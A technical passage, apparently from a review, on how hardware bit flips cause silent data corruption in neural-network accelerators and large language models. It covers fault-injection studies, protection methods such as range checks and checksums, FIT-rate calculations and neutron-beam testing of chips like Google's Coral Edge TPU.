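| AlexNet | 32-bit, 16-bit floating point | Flip-flops and memories | 0.38%, 0.32% |
| VGG16 | 32-bit fixed point | Neuron outputs | 1.04% |
| AlexNet | 8-bit integer | Neuron outputs | 0.80% |
| ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet | 8-bit integer | Neuron outputs | 0.70%, 0.35% |
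| AlexNet (CIFAR-10) | 32-bit fixed point | Neuron outputs | 0.32% |
| GoogleNet, ResNet50 | 8-bit integer | Neuron outputs | 0.30%, 0.25% |
| VGG19 | 8-bit integer | Neuron outputs | 0.15% |
| Dave, Comma.ai (steering) | 32-bit fixed point | Neuron outputs | 0.12%, 0.09% |
| VGG11 (traffic signs) | 32-bit fixed point | Neuron outputs | 0.10% |

Only differences within a single study are informative. The same team measured NiN in both floating-point formats, and its probability fell almost sixfold between them. VGG16 and VGG19 have nearly the same design, but their probabilities differ by a factor of seven because they come from two studies that used different number formats and injection tools. Injecting faults into neuron outputs also leaves out faults that the hardware would have masked before they reached an output, and it doesn't capture how one faulty stored weight corrupts many outputs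 at once.

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* also tested Dave and Comma.ai with 32-bit fixed-point numbers, and found SDC probabilities of 20.42% and 24.98%, averaged over four thresholds for steering-angle error. These are 170 and 270 times the figures in the table. The networks are the same, so the gap must come from the choice of faults, the inputs or the definition of an SDC. A probability from one study should not go into a FIT calculation that assumes another study's faults.

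### How protection changes the numbers

Protection can prevent faults, correct their effects or raise an alarm, and each of these moves different numbers.

| Method | Raw fault rate | SDC probability | Detected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening the most sensitive latches | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Range checks | No change | Falls | Rise |
| Ranger (clamping) | No change | Falls | No change |
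| Checksums | No change | Falls | Rise |

Hardened latches contain extra circuitry that makes them less likely to flip. Li and colleagues considered three designs. The smallest takes 15% more area than an ordinary latch and reduces flips 6.3-fold, while the strongest takes 3.5 times the area and reduces them a million-fold. Using the strong designs only for the most dangerous bits cut AlexNet's latch FIT rate 100-fold, with about 20% more latch area in 16-bit floating point and 25% more in 16-bit fixed point. The SDC probability also falls, because the faults that still occur are mostly in harmless bits.

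Hardening achieves almost nothing on a chip with unprotected buffers, because the buffers account for nearly all of the FIT rate. Hardening alone was also insufficient for the Ethos-U55, even though Tyagi and colleagues assumed that its memories already had error correction or parity. To meet their FIT limit, they also had to duplicate the data-flow controller and the weight decoder. Their summary puts the added area at 38%, but one of their detailed results puts it at 53%.

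Range checks work because harmful values are usually far outside the normal range. Before deployment, Li and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest activation in each layer and added a 10% margin. The host processor then checks each layer's results while the accelerator computes the next layer. For Eyeriss, this cut the SDC FIT rate from 8.55 to 0.35 in 32-bit floating point and from 2.63 to 0.79 in 16-bit floating point. The 32-bit format improved more because its errors are larger and easier to detect. The team didn't test the checks on ConvNet or on the formats with 5 integer bits, where harmful errors are too similar to normal values.

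A range check detects errors without correcting them. It turns an SDC into a DUE, and the system must then stop or repeat the calculation. It also raises alarms for harmless faults. The team reports a precision of about 90%, but defines this as one minus the share of all injected faults that are harmless and trigger an alarm, so nearly 10% of injected faults raised false alarms. If 1% of faults cause SDCs and the detector catches 92.5% of those, more than nine out of ten alarms are false.

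False alarms can far outnumber the SDCs that the checks prevent. The Eyeriss buffers have about 235 raw faults per billion hours. In 16-bit floating point, the checks prevent 1.84 SDCs in that time, which cuts the SDC FIT rate by 70%. If 10% of all faults cause false alarms, the checks also raise about 23 of them, for a total of about 25 alarms. This is a rough estimate, since the 10% is an average over several formats and components. An alarm may require only one repeated inference, but a car that needs an answer within 33 milliseconds may not have time for one.

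Ranger avoids the stoppage by replacing an out-of-range value with the nearest limit. If the limit is 10 and a fault turns a 2 into 1,026, the next layer receives 10, which is still wrong but usually close enough. The Ranger paper reports that the average SDC probability of six classifiers fell from 14.92% to 0.44%, a 34-fold reduction. The reduction was 50-fold for Comma.ai but only about threefold for Dave, whose output, an angle in radians, is more sensitive to small errors. Ranger added about 0.5% more computation and did not reduce accuracy.

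The tests of Ranger left out faults in the last fully connected layer, where clamping doesn't help. That layer is a tiny part of the network, so a designer could duplicate it with little overhead. Ranger doesn't report when it corrects a value, so a chip with a permanent fault could keep producing bad values unnoticed.

Designers of memory codes face a similar choice between stoppages and silent errors. GPU memories typically store 16 check bits with every 256 bits of data. Ko and colleagues compare two codes that use these bits. A code that corrects one flipped bit detects about 99.6% of errors of more than two bits. A code that corrects a whole corrupted byte causes fewer stoppages, but it detects only about 86.8% of the errors it can't correct, and the rest become silent errors.

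Unlike memory codes, checksums can protect the arithmetic itself. If a chip multiplies matrices *A* and *B* to get *C*, then for any list of numbers *r*, *C* × *r* must equal *A* × (*B* × *r*). Checking this takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. If *r* is all ones, the check compares row sums, and two errors of +5 and −5 in the same row cancel out. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) instead builds *r* from random numbers chosen after the multiplication, which makes the chance of missing an error less than 1 in 2¹⁴¹.

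One method checks 8-bit integer matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, whose 32-bit accumulators have no error correction. It detected all 560 error patterns written into the results and all 60 injected into running instructions. The check took three times as long as the multiplication itself for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, 49% as long for 16,384, and 11% as long for 65,536. It reduced the speed of a complete language model by 30%, but that test used a single prompt and 24 generated tokens.

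The method can also locate and repair the wrong values, but repeating the multiplication was faster in every case measured. It works only for integers, because rounding in floating point makes the two sides of the equation differ slightly even without a fault. Block floating point has the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues found that conventional checksums raised many false alarms with it. They instead apply the checksum only to the integer part of the calculation and compute the shared exponents twice. This detected at least 98% of faults and slowed the chip by 3.55% on average.

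## How do hardware faults affect large language models?

Unlike an image classifier, which processes each image separately, a large language model builds its answer in hundreds or thousands of steps. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so an error can spread to later steps. The software that runs the model also processes many users' requests together, so one fault can affect several answers.

### From prompt to answer

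The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill. The tokens go through a stack of transformer blocks, each with two main parts. An attention layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. For every token, the attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them in the key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to process the prompt again. The model compares each later token with the stored keys to determine how much of each stored value to use.

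Prefill also produces the first token of the answer. The model takes that token as its next input, adds its key and value to the cache and generates the second token. It repeats this step, known as decoding, until the answer is complete.

A language model continues from the text it has already written, so a wrong token can affect later ones. If the model writes 47 instead of 42 in the second line of a calculation, it will probably carry on with 47. Most wrong tokens do less harm than this. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step of one maths answer, from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed at around 100% for most steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suspect that the sensitive tokens are numbers and logical turning points, not words such as "the".

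A tiny initial error can change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences caused by changing the batch size or number of GPUs can alter early tokens and lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought.

### One flipped bit per answer

Huang and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B on 13 tasks, using about 3,000 GPU-hours. In each run they flipped one bit, either in an activation (a computation fault) or in a weight (a memory fault). They treated the step that produces the first token as a separate stage. The table shows the three models' average accuracy on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HumanEval (programming problems).

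| Task and fault | No fault | Prefill | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, activation | 83.71% | 82.81% | 79.47% | 83.71% |
| BoolQ, weight | 83.71% | 82.05% | 83.12% | 83.71% |
| HumanEval, activation | 42.43% | 40.18% | 38.48% | 41.99% |
| HumanEval, weight | 42.43% | 38.23% | 37.43% | 41.85% |

The paper reports that the largest losses were 4.25% for multiple-choice tasks (activation faults on BoolQ) and 5.01% for generative tasks (weight faults on HumanEval). Both figures are in percentage points and come from the first-token column. Relative to the original accuracy, the losses are 5.1% and 11.8%. These are averages over the three models, and some individual models lost more, such as Phi with 4.65 points on BoolQ and Gemma with 5.31 on HumanEval.

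On BoolQ, an activation fault in the first-token step does far more harm than a weight fault, because it directly disturbs the calculation that chooses the answer. On HumanEval, the weight fault is worse because the model keeps using the damaged weight for every line of the program, whereas the activation fault lasts for one step.

These maxima overstate the harm from a computation fault at a random moment. In a 200-token program, generating the first token is one of about 200 steps, so most faults occur later, when the average loss on HumanEval was only 0.44 points. That figure is probably somewhat low, because some faults occurred after the useful part of a short answer. Huang and colleagues propose a safeguard that generates the first token twice and compares the results. It caught 82.2% of harmful computation faults in the first two stages and delayed the first token by only 3.37%, but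 its value is limited because it can't catch faults in later steps, where most of them occur.

### Which parts are most sensitive?

In Huang and colleagues' tests, faults did the most damage in the last three or four blocks. With Phi on ARC, a set of science questions, accuracy was 81.3% to 82.2% for faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.2% to 80.4% for faults in the last three. As in image classifiers, a late error passes through few remaining layers that could shrink it.

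The down-projection, the final layer of the MLP, was the most sensitive part of the last block. The MLP expands each token's list of numbers, from 3,072 to 16,384 in Phi, and the down-projection compresses it again. Faults there lowered accuracy on BoolQ by 7 to 10 points, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the compression, which they think concentrates errors. The layer's position may explain it just as well, because the output of the last down-projection goes almost directly into the choice of token, while an error in the expansion layer still has to pass through an activation function and another multiplication.

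Chai and colleagues found a different pattern when they injected faults into GPU instructions. The output layer, which turns the last block's result into a score for each token, was the most vulnerable component in all six models. But in Llama 3.2 3B the most vulnerable block was the first, with an error rate of nearly 30%, and in GPT-2 large the sensitive blocks were at the beginning and in the middle. An engineer who protects only the last few blocks based on results from Phi may therefore leave the most vulnerable block of another model exposed.

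Number format had more consistent effects. Huang and colleagues rank 8-bit integers as the most resilient, followed by 16-bit floating point, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Sun and colleagues found the same order for the three floating-point formats, and models they compressed to 4-bit or 8-bit integers kept nearly 100% of their scores despite faults. In 16-bit floating point, flipping the highest exponent bit does the most damage. It cut Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84% to 63%, while flipping any other bit left accuracy at 80% or higher.

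These rankings are per fault, so they don't account for wider formats having more bits for particles to hit. A random flip is half as likely to strike the highest exponent bit in a 32-bit number as in bfloat16, which has the same eight exponent bits. But the 32-bit model takes up twice as much memory, so at the same raw fault rate per bit it has twice as many flips, which cancels the advantage. A 4-bit model does better per fault and also has fewer bits to hit.

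Changing the number format to protect against faults can also lower overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues ran Phi's down-projections in 8-bit integers, which raised its accuracy on ARC after a first-token fault from 81.76% to 83.01% but lowered its accuracy without a fault from 85.20% to 84.39%. The change would therefore improve overall accuracy only if such a fault struck in more than 39% of answers. Realistic fault rates are far lower, so the change would cause far more wrong answers than it prevents, although an operator might still want the smaller format for other reasons.

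### Damaged weights

Sun and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments, with more than 13 million fault injections. The faults lowered scores by 2.28% on average. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems with two flipped bits in one weight. These drops are relative to the fault-free score, so they are not comparable with Huang and colleagues' results, which are in percentage points.

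Weight faults did more harm than computation faults on average. A computation fault corrupts an activation for a single token, and the next normalization layer often shrinks the faulty value. But the model applies a faulty weight to every token, so the error appears at the same position in every token's result and spreads to the next layer's entire output.

When two bits flipped in a weight, 13.28% of answers to the maths problems were obviously broken, with repeated or meaningless tokens, compared with about 1% for computation faults. Sun and colleagues found that flips in the highest exponent bit caused most of the broken answers. If two of a weight's 16 bits flip at random, the chance that this bit is one of them is 12.5%. That is close to the share of broken answers, which suggests that flipping this bit in a weight nearly always ruins the text. A user or a simple filter would notice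 such failures, so they are less dangerous than a wrong number in a fluent answer.

Sun and colleagues flip two bits because ECC in GPU memory would repair a single flip. But ECC on a working data-centre GPU would normally detect and report a double flip, so these faults would not usually be silent. The results are better evidence about memory without ECC, or about rarer errors that get past ECC.

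Huang and colleagues also tried flipping two bits in one weight, using Phi on all 13 tasks. Average accuracy fell from 63.97% with one flip to 61.92% with two, which they describe as "slightly lower" resilience. Phi's average without faults is 65.54%, so the loss more than doubled, from 1.6 percentage points to 3.6. One would expect the loss to double if nearly all the harm came from one dangerous bit position, because two flips are twice as likely to hit it.

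### Reasoning steps and expert layers

Sun and colleagues found that faults reduced scores by an average of 3.2% on generative tasks and 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks. A fault in a multiple-choice test can shift the model's scores for the options without changing which one is highest, whereas a wrong token in a long answer can lead to errors in every later step.

A longer answer also gives the model more chance to recover from a fault. When Sun and colleagues injected computation faults only into the reasoning that precedes a maths answer, the faults hardly ever harmed the final answer. Accuracy under weight faults was also higher with reasoning than without it, although it still fell by around 10%. Beam search can also help a model recover, because it keeps several candidate texts and drops those that become improbable. It was more resilient than greedy decoding for two models fine-tuned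 for translation and summarization. Two candidates gave most of the benefit, and adding more mainly increased the running time.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token to only some of the MLPs. A fault in an unused expert has no effect. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini with a mixture-of-experts model from the same series. A weight fault during prefill lowered the ordinary model's ARC score by 1.38 points and the mixture's by 0.66. Sun and colleagues compared a different pair of models and found the mixture slightly more vulnerable on multiple-choice tasks but less vulnerable on generative ones. In their explanation, a faulty expert disturbs many tokens in the first pass and changes the router's later choices, but the model often doesn't use that expert in subsequent steps.

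Both comparisons again measure harm per fault. The Phi mixture has 41.9 billion parameters and the ordinary model has 3.8 billion, so the mixture has 11 times as many bits that a fault could corrupt. If neither model had memory protection, the mixture would have 11 times as many weight faults, each with about half the effect on ARC. It would therefore lose about five times as much accuracy over the same period.

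### Crashes and silent errors

Faults injected into a network's numbers rarely crash the program, but those that Chai and colleagues injected into GPU instructions often did. The team tested two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

On average, 78.3% of single faults had no effect on the output, and 21.7% caused a silent error, a crash or a hang. The paper reports 200 silent errors from 3,000 runs on each of six models, but doesn't make clear whether 200 is the count for one model or the total for all six. It is more likely the total, because 200 out of 18,000 runs is 1.1%, which fits the results for individual bit positions. If so, about 1 fault in 90 caused a silent error and about 1 in 5 caused a crash or hang.

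Crashes were common because many instructions handle addresses. Flipping a bit in an address often makes it point outside the memory the program may use, and the GPU then stops the program. Wrong numbers caused 89% of the silent errors. The other 11% came from wrong but valid addresses, which made the program read or write the wrong data. Flips in the highest exponent bit caused silent errors up to 24% of the time, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits.

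With eight faults per run, 85.6% of runs went wrong. If each fault independently had a 78.3% chance of leaving the run unharmed, the figure would be 1 − 0.783⁸, or 86%, so the faults don't seem to cancel or reinforce each other much. Silent errors rose more slowly than crashes as the number of faults increased, because a crashed program can't return a wrong answer.

Larger models in each family had a smaller combined share of silent errors, crashes and hangs. Sun and colleagues measured only accuracy and saw no clear trend between Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Even if a larger model masks more faults, it usually needs more chips or more time per answer, so it is exposed to more faults.

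The evidence on task difficulty is weaker. In Chai and colleagues' tests, faults degraded text prediction and summarization most, while some models still solved a school maths problem about 60% of the time after eight faults. Sun and colleagues found the same maths test to be the most vulnerable of all their tasks. The disagreement isn't surprising, because Chai and colleagues compared only six inputs. Instruction-level injection is so slow that they used a single question or passage from each data set.

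### One fault or a share of all bits

Some researchers flip a fixed share of a model's bits, called the bit error rate, instead of one bit per run. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* to imitate errors in an accelerator's on-chip memory. They flipped between one in a trillion and one in ten thousand of the bits in several models' weights, then tested the models on competition maths and programming problems.

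The corrupted answers fell into four types: meaningless tokens, a switch to another language, faulty logic in fluent text, and answers that stopped too early. Faulty logic dominated at low bit error rates and meaningless tokens at high ones. The change was gradual in maths, where the other two types appeared at intermediate rates, but abrupt in programming, where all the corrupted answers consisted of meaningless tokens once the rate passed one in a billion.

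The number of flips probably explains that threshold. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so a bit error rate of one in a billion means about 112 flips. On average, seven of these hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, and the chance that none do is only about 0.1%. At a rate of one in a hundred billion, there is about one flip, and the chance that no weight's highest exponent bit is hit rises to 93%.

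At the lowest rate, one in a trillion, nearly nine runs in ten on such a model would contain no bit flip. Wen and colleagues don't mention excluding problems that the models get wrong even without flips, so some of the "faulty logic" at such low rates may be ordinary mistakes.

A model can look robust when failures are measured per fault and fragile when they are measured at a given bit error rate. At one flip in a billion bits, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights receives 112 flips. If 1% of single flips change an answer and flips act independently, 112 flips change it 68% of the time. The choice of measure also affects how models of different sizes compare. At the same error rate, a model with 1.5 billion weights receives only 24 flips. The larger model could therefore mask a greater share of faults and still fail at a lower bit error rate, which may be why Wen and colleagues saw some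 larger models degrade first.

Neither number is a rate per unit of time. At a raw fault rate of 20 FIT per megabit, close to the figure Li and colleagues assumed for Eyeriss, each bit has a 2 in 100 trillion chance of flipping per hour. Unprotected memory would have to go about 50 hours without a reload to reach a bit error rate of one in a trillion, and nearly six years to reach one in a billion. The upper part of Wen and colleagues' range therefore applies to chips at very low voltage or under strong radiation, not to ordinary servers with occasional particle strikes.

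### From faults to responses

To estimate how many answers hardware corrupts, an operator needs an SDC FIT rate for the chips. Suppose a model runs on eight chips with 100 SDC FIT each and takes 60 seconds to write a response. The group has a rate of 800 FIT, and the conversion from hours to inferences gives

800 × 60 / (3.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁸,

or one corrupted response in 75 million. A service that sends a billion responses a day would corrupt about 13 of them. If crashes and silent errors occur in the proportions that Chai and colleagues found, the same faults would also crash or hang about 250 responses a day.

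In this calculation, the eight chips handle one response at a time. At 60 seconds per response, a billion responses a day would then need 5.6 million chips. Real services process requests in batches, because the chips can load each weight once and use it for many requests. With 64 responses at a time, about 87,000 chips are enough. They form nearly 11,000 groups, which together have a harmful fault about once every five days.

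The number of corrupted responses now depends on what the fault hits. If each fault changes an activation that belongs to one request, it corrupts one of the 64 responses, and the service has one corrupted response every five days instead of 13 a day. If each fault corrupts the whole batch, the average is still 13 a day, but the corrupted responses arrive 64 at a time, several days apart.

A fault in a resident weight, one that stays in memory from request to request, can affect many more responses. Each group produces about 92,000 responses a day. Suppose that 10 of its 800 FIT come from flips in resident weights, each such flip changes a tenth of the responses, and the operator reloads the model weekly. A flip then lasts three and a half days on average and changes about 32,000 responses.

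| What a harmful fault spoils | Harmful faults per day | Corrupted responses per day |
|---|---|---|
| One response (800 FIT per group) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| A batch of 64 (800 FIT per group) | 0.21 | 13 |
| A tenth of responses until the weekly reload (10 FIT per group) | 0.0026 | 84 |

In the last row, the whole service has a harmful fault only about once a year, yet the average number of bad responses is six times as high as in the simple estimate. In a FIT budget, adding 10 FIT to 800 would increase the total by only about 1%. Reloading the weights more often or comparing them with a stored checksum would limit the damage without changing the FIT rate.

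ECC should prevent most of these cases by correcting single flips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes this protection for the memory and caches of NVIDIA's A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. When ECC can't correct an error, the A100 and H100 also try to contain it by ending the programs that use the faulty memory. In one case the containment failed, and the error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset. The error was logged, so it wasn't silent, but it shows how long a fault can stay in a running machine.

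### Shared prompts

The key-value cache can also outlast a single request. Many services start every conversation with the same instructions, and serving software such as vLLM computes the keys and values for that text once and reuses them. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped single bits in these shared values while Qwen3-8B answered 2 to 32 requests at a time.

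One flip changed the response text for 20% to 92% of the requests that used the shared prompt, depending on the bit. Requests with a different prompt were unaffected. On average, about 45% of responses changed at every batch size, so the number of changed responses grew in proportion to the batch. In 240 further runs on two models, the response to the hundredth request after the flip was about as likely to change as the response to the first.

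A group that produces 92,000 responses a day completes about 3,800 an hour. If those responses all share a prompt and a flipped value stays in the cache for that hour, about 1,700 of them will change.

Most of the changed responses remained fluent, and many were probably as good as the originals. In one, a suggestion to label an atom "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". Flipping the least significant bit changes a stored value by less than 1%, yet it altered about 20% of responses. This suggests that many token choices are so close that a tiny error can change them, as a change in rounding can. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of cache faults on accuracy and found it much milder, with losses of only 0.2 to 0.8 points on ARC. But accuracy varied with the fault's location, from 82.5% for faults in one layer of Phi's cache to 73.3% for faults in the next.

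Yamamoto and Matsuura also tested a checksum that vLLM verifies each time it reuses a shared block. The checksum detected all 120 injected flips, and the software then recomputed the damaged blocks. A flip can still affect the batch in progress, but not later ones. The check didn't measurably slow the model, although they tested it with one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, copying the blocks to the processor would take longer.

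### How far the results carry over

The largest model in any of these experiments had 42 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. All were open models, because injecting a fault requires access to the weights or the running program. Nobody has published comparable tests of the leading commercial models, which are closed. The experiments disagree about sensitive layers and mixtures of experts, which suggests that their detailed rankings won't carry over to other models. The danger of errors in the highest exponent bit probably applies more widely, because it follows from the number format.

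Most of the experiments used greedy decoding, which hides some harmful faults. The answers were also short, limited to 512 tokens for HumanEval programs and 128 for the shared-prompt responses, whereas an agent may work for hours. On the eight chips above, a ten-hour task has a 1 in 125,000 chance of encountering a harmful fault, 600 times the chance for a 60-second response. The agent might notice and correct the error, or act on it before anyone checks.

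The rate of 100 FIT per chip is an assumption, and little public data exists to replace it. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes neutron tests of a data-centre GPU but gives only relative FIT rates. Cui and colleagues collected two and a half years of error logs from more than a thousand GPUs, but silent errors do not appear in logs. The simple estimate of 13 corrupted responses a day is proportional to the assumed rate, so it would be about one a week at 1 FIT per chip and about 1,300 a day at 10,000 FIT.

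## How is a FIT rate measured in a particle beam?

A beam test measures a FIT rate directly. Researchers run a network on a chip in a neutron beam and count the wrong outputs and crashes. Fault injection instead estimates an SDC probability, which engineers can convert to a FIT rate only if they know the raw fault rate.

Many teams use ChipIr, a beamline in Britain where protons hit a tungsten target and knock out neutrons. These neutrons have a similar range of energies to those that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, but they arrive at up to a billion times the rate, according to *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022).

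A computer outside the beam controls the test. It sends images to the chip, compares each output with a saved fault-free output, and logs any difference as an SDC. If the chip stops responding, the computer logs a DUE and restarts the chip.

The beam must be weak enough that two particles rarely disturb the same run, because two strikes in one run almost never happen in nature. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* kept errors below one per 1,000 runs. At that rate, about one faulty run in 2,000 contains a second harmful strike. Testers also need to reload the weights after an error, or a single flipped weight may produce a long series of wrong outputs that look like separate events.

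### From counts to FIT

The first result of a beam test is a cross-section:

cross-section = number of errors / fluence,

where the fluence is the number of particles that passed through each square centimetre during the test. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues describe the cross-section as the area of the circuit that produces an error if a particle hits it. It is usually tiny. For one image classifier on a small Google chip it is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ cm², or 1.7 square micrometres.

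Multiplying the cross-section by the natural flux, in particles per square centimetre per hour, gives errors per hour. Therefore

FIT = cross-section × natural flux × 10⁹.

The neutron flux usually comes from JESD89, a JEDEC standard for soft errors. *On the Vulnerability of UMOSFETs in Terrestrial Radiation Environments* (2025) summarizes the standard's reference conditions as those of New York City at sea level, outdoors, with mid-level solar activity. Most papers on neural networks use 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. *Accelerated Neutron SER Testing and Calculation of Terrestrial Failure Rates*, Patel's guide to testing Cypress memory chips, uses 12, which lowers every FIT rate by about 8%.

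Suppose a hypothetical chip spends 10 hours in a beam of 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second and produces 100 SDCs. The fluence is 1.26 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre, so the cross-section is 100 / (1.26 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². Multiplying this by the New York flux of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, and by the 10⁹ hours in the definition of FIT, gives 10.3 FIT. The 10 hours in the beam are equivalent to 9.7 billion hours in New York. Each beam hour therefore represents about a billion hours, so at this beam intensity the number of SDCs per beam hour is roughly the FIT rate.

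A second test of the same chip would probably not produce exactly 100 SDCs. If strikes are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and a 95% confidence interval for the expected count, given *k* observed events, runs from

χ²(0.025; 2*k*) / 2 to χ²(0.975; 2*k* + 2) / 2.

Here χ²(*p*; *d*) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with *d* degrees of freedom falls with probability *p*. For zero events, the lower limit is zero. Dividing the limits by 9.7 converts them to FIT for this test.

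| Events in 10 hours | 95% interval for the expected count | FIT | 95% interval for FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 | 0 to 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 0.41 | 0.11 to 1.06 |
| 25 | 16.2 to 36.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 to 3.8 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 10.3 | 8.4 to 12.6 |

With only four events, the upper limit of the confidence interval is more than nine times the lower one. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as much beam time. Even 100 events aren't enough to tell whether this chip meets the 10 FIT automotive limit.

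A published FIT rate may be an upper limit from a test that produced no failures of that kind. Patel explains that this is the case for the maximum rates in Cypress datasheets for two rare kinds of failure.

The interval covers only chance variation in the count. Patel also reports that two facilities with a full range of neutron energies gave FIT rates 45% to 70% higher than beams tuned to single energies. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* deals with such differences by running a common test with a known FIT rate at each facility.

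### Altitude and surroundings

Air absorbs neutrons, so a chip on a mountain receives more of them than the same chip at sea level. As a rule of thumb, the neutron flux rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, each time the mass of air overhead falls by 131 grams per square centimetre. Denver, at 1,600 metres, has about 180 grams per square centimetre less air overhead than a city at sea level, so its flux is about four times as high. The chip with 10.3 FIT in New York would have about 41 FIT in Denver.

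The cross-section stays the same, so an engineer can adjust a published FIT rate by changing only the flux. Texas Instruments (2021) lets customers make this adjustment to its failure-rate estimates for one chip. Latitude and solar activity also change the flux, as *Altitude and latitude variations in avionics SEU and atmospheric neutron flux* describes for aircraft.

Thermal (slow) neutrons need a separate test. They cause errors mainly by reacting with boron-10, an isotope in some chips, and manufacturers rarely publish how much of it they use. In *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022) found that the cross-sections of two networks were 23 and 36 times smaller for thermal neutrons than for fast ones. They did not convert these results to FIT because the thermal flux depends on the materials around the chip.

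### Google's Coral chip

Rech Junior and colleagues tested the Coral Edge TPU (tensor processing unit), a low-power Google accelerator for neural networks that calculates with 8-bit integers and has no error correction on its input buffers. They put four of the chips in the fast-neutron beam at ChipIr for more than 241 hours in total, equivalent to about 30 million years of natural neutron exposure in New York.

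Any difference in the output counted as an SDC. The team called an SDC critical if it changed a label or the number of detected objects, or moved an object so far that less than half of it overlapped with its original position. The table shows the four pre-trained networks that Google supplied. The FIT rates are calculated from the published cross-sections at a flux of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour.

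| Network | Task | SDC cross-section (10⁻⁹ cm²) | SDC FIT | Critical share of SDCs | Critical SDC FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Classification | 18.10 | 235 | 0.06% | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 16.81 | 219 | 0.11% | 0.24 |
| MobileNet v2 | Detection | 55.09 | 716 | 0.69% | 4.9 |
| MobileDet | Detection | 54.85 | 713 | 4.73% | 34 |

The paper gives about 270 FIT for ResNet-50, based on a cross-section of about 19 × 10⁻⁹ cm², but that cross-section works out to 247 FIT. The cross-section in the paper's chart works out to 219 FIT.

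By the stricter criterion, the two classifiers are far below 10 FIT, although they silently produce a slightly different output more than 200 times per billion hours. Their critical shares are also much lower than the 5.5% that Li and colleagues found by injecting faults into AlexNet. The Coral's number format is a likely reason. When the team ran single convolutions on the chip, 91% of the SDCs contained values off by exactly one, such as 81 instead of 80. Most affected only one element of the output.

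The low critical rates are based on few events. If the team divided the beam time evenly among its 16 test programs, ResNet-50 had about 3,600 SDCs, about four of them critical. The 95% interval for its critical FIT rate would then be about 0.07 to 0.6.

The detectors have more SDCs because they output a position as well as a label and a probability for each object. Rech Junior and colleagues also retrained MobileNet to recognize fewer classes. The cross-section was 55 with 90 classes, about 32 with 14, and about 46 with two. They conclude that reducing the number of classes makes the network more reliable, but the rise between 14 classes and two means that the number of classes can't be the only cause. The two-class version also used a different data set, of pets.

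Crashes and hangs were rare, at 6 to 8 FIT for the four networks, partly because the Coral's driver software runs on the host computer, which was outside the beam.

In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) tested vision transformers on the same chip. These models divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The team irradiated four chips for 266 hours. The paper equates this to 258 billion years of natural exposure, but the stated flux gives 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years.

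ViT-16, the larger of two standard models, had an SDC FIT rate 5.3 times that of the smaller, ViT-8. ViT-16 has twice as many attention heads, the units that relate patches to one another, and each head is twice as large. Since single heads of the two sizes had similar FIT rates, Coelho and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the number of heads. ViT-8's rate was 1.7 times that of a model that uses convolutions to create the patches.

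The team also tested which part of the model causes wrong labels. They couldn't read intermediate results from the Coral, so they ran parts of the model separately in the beam, saved the corrupted outputs and fed them into the full model afterward. Errors in the transformer layers were the most frequent but rarely changed the label. Errors in the first step, which converts the image into patches, changed the label in about 15% of cases for ViT-8 and 20% for ViT-16. This step takes little computation, so a designer could run it twice with almost no overhead.

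Chai and colleagues mention a related study by Roquet and colleagues, who evaluated large vision transformers on two NVIDIA GPU architectures.

### GPUs

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* reports beam tests of two NVIDIA GPUs, the K40 and the newer V100, at ChipIr and at Los Alamos in the United States. The K40 ran two object detectors, YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN, and the classifier ResNet, while the V100 ran YOLOv3. Each network ran for at least 24 hours. To protect commercially sensitive information, the paper gives FIT rates only relative to one another, so readers can compare the networks but can't check whether any of them meets a 10 FIT limit.

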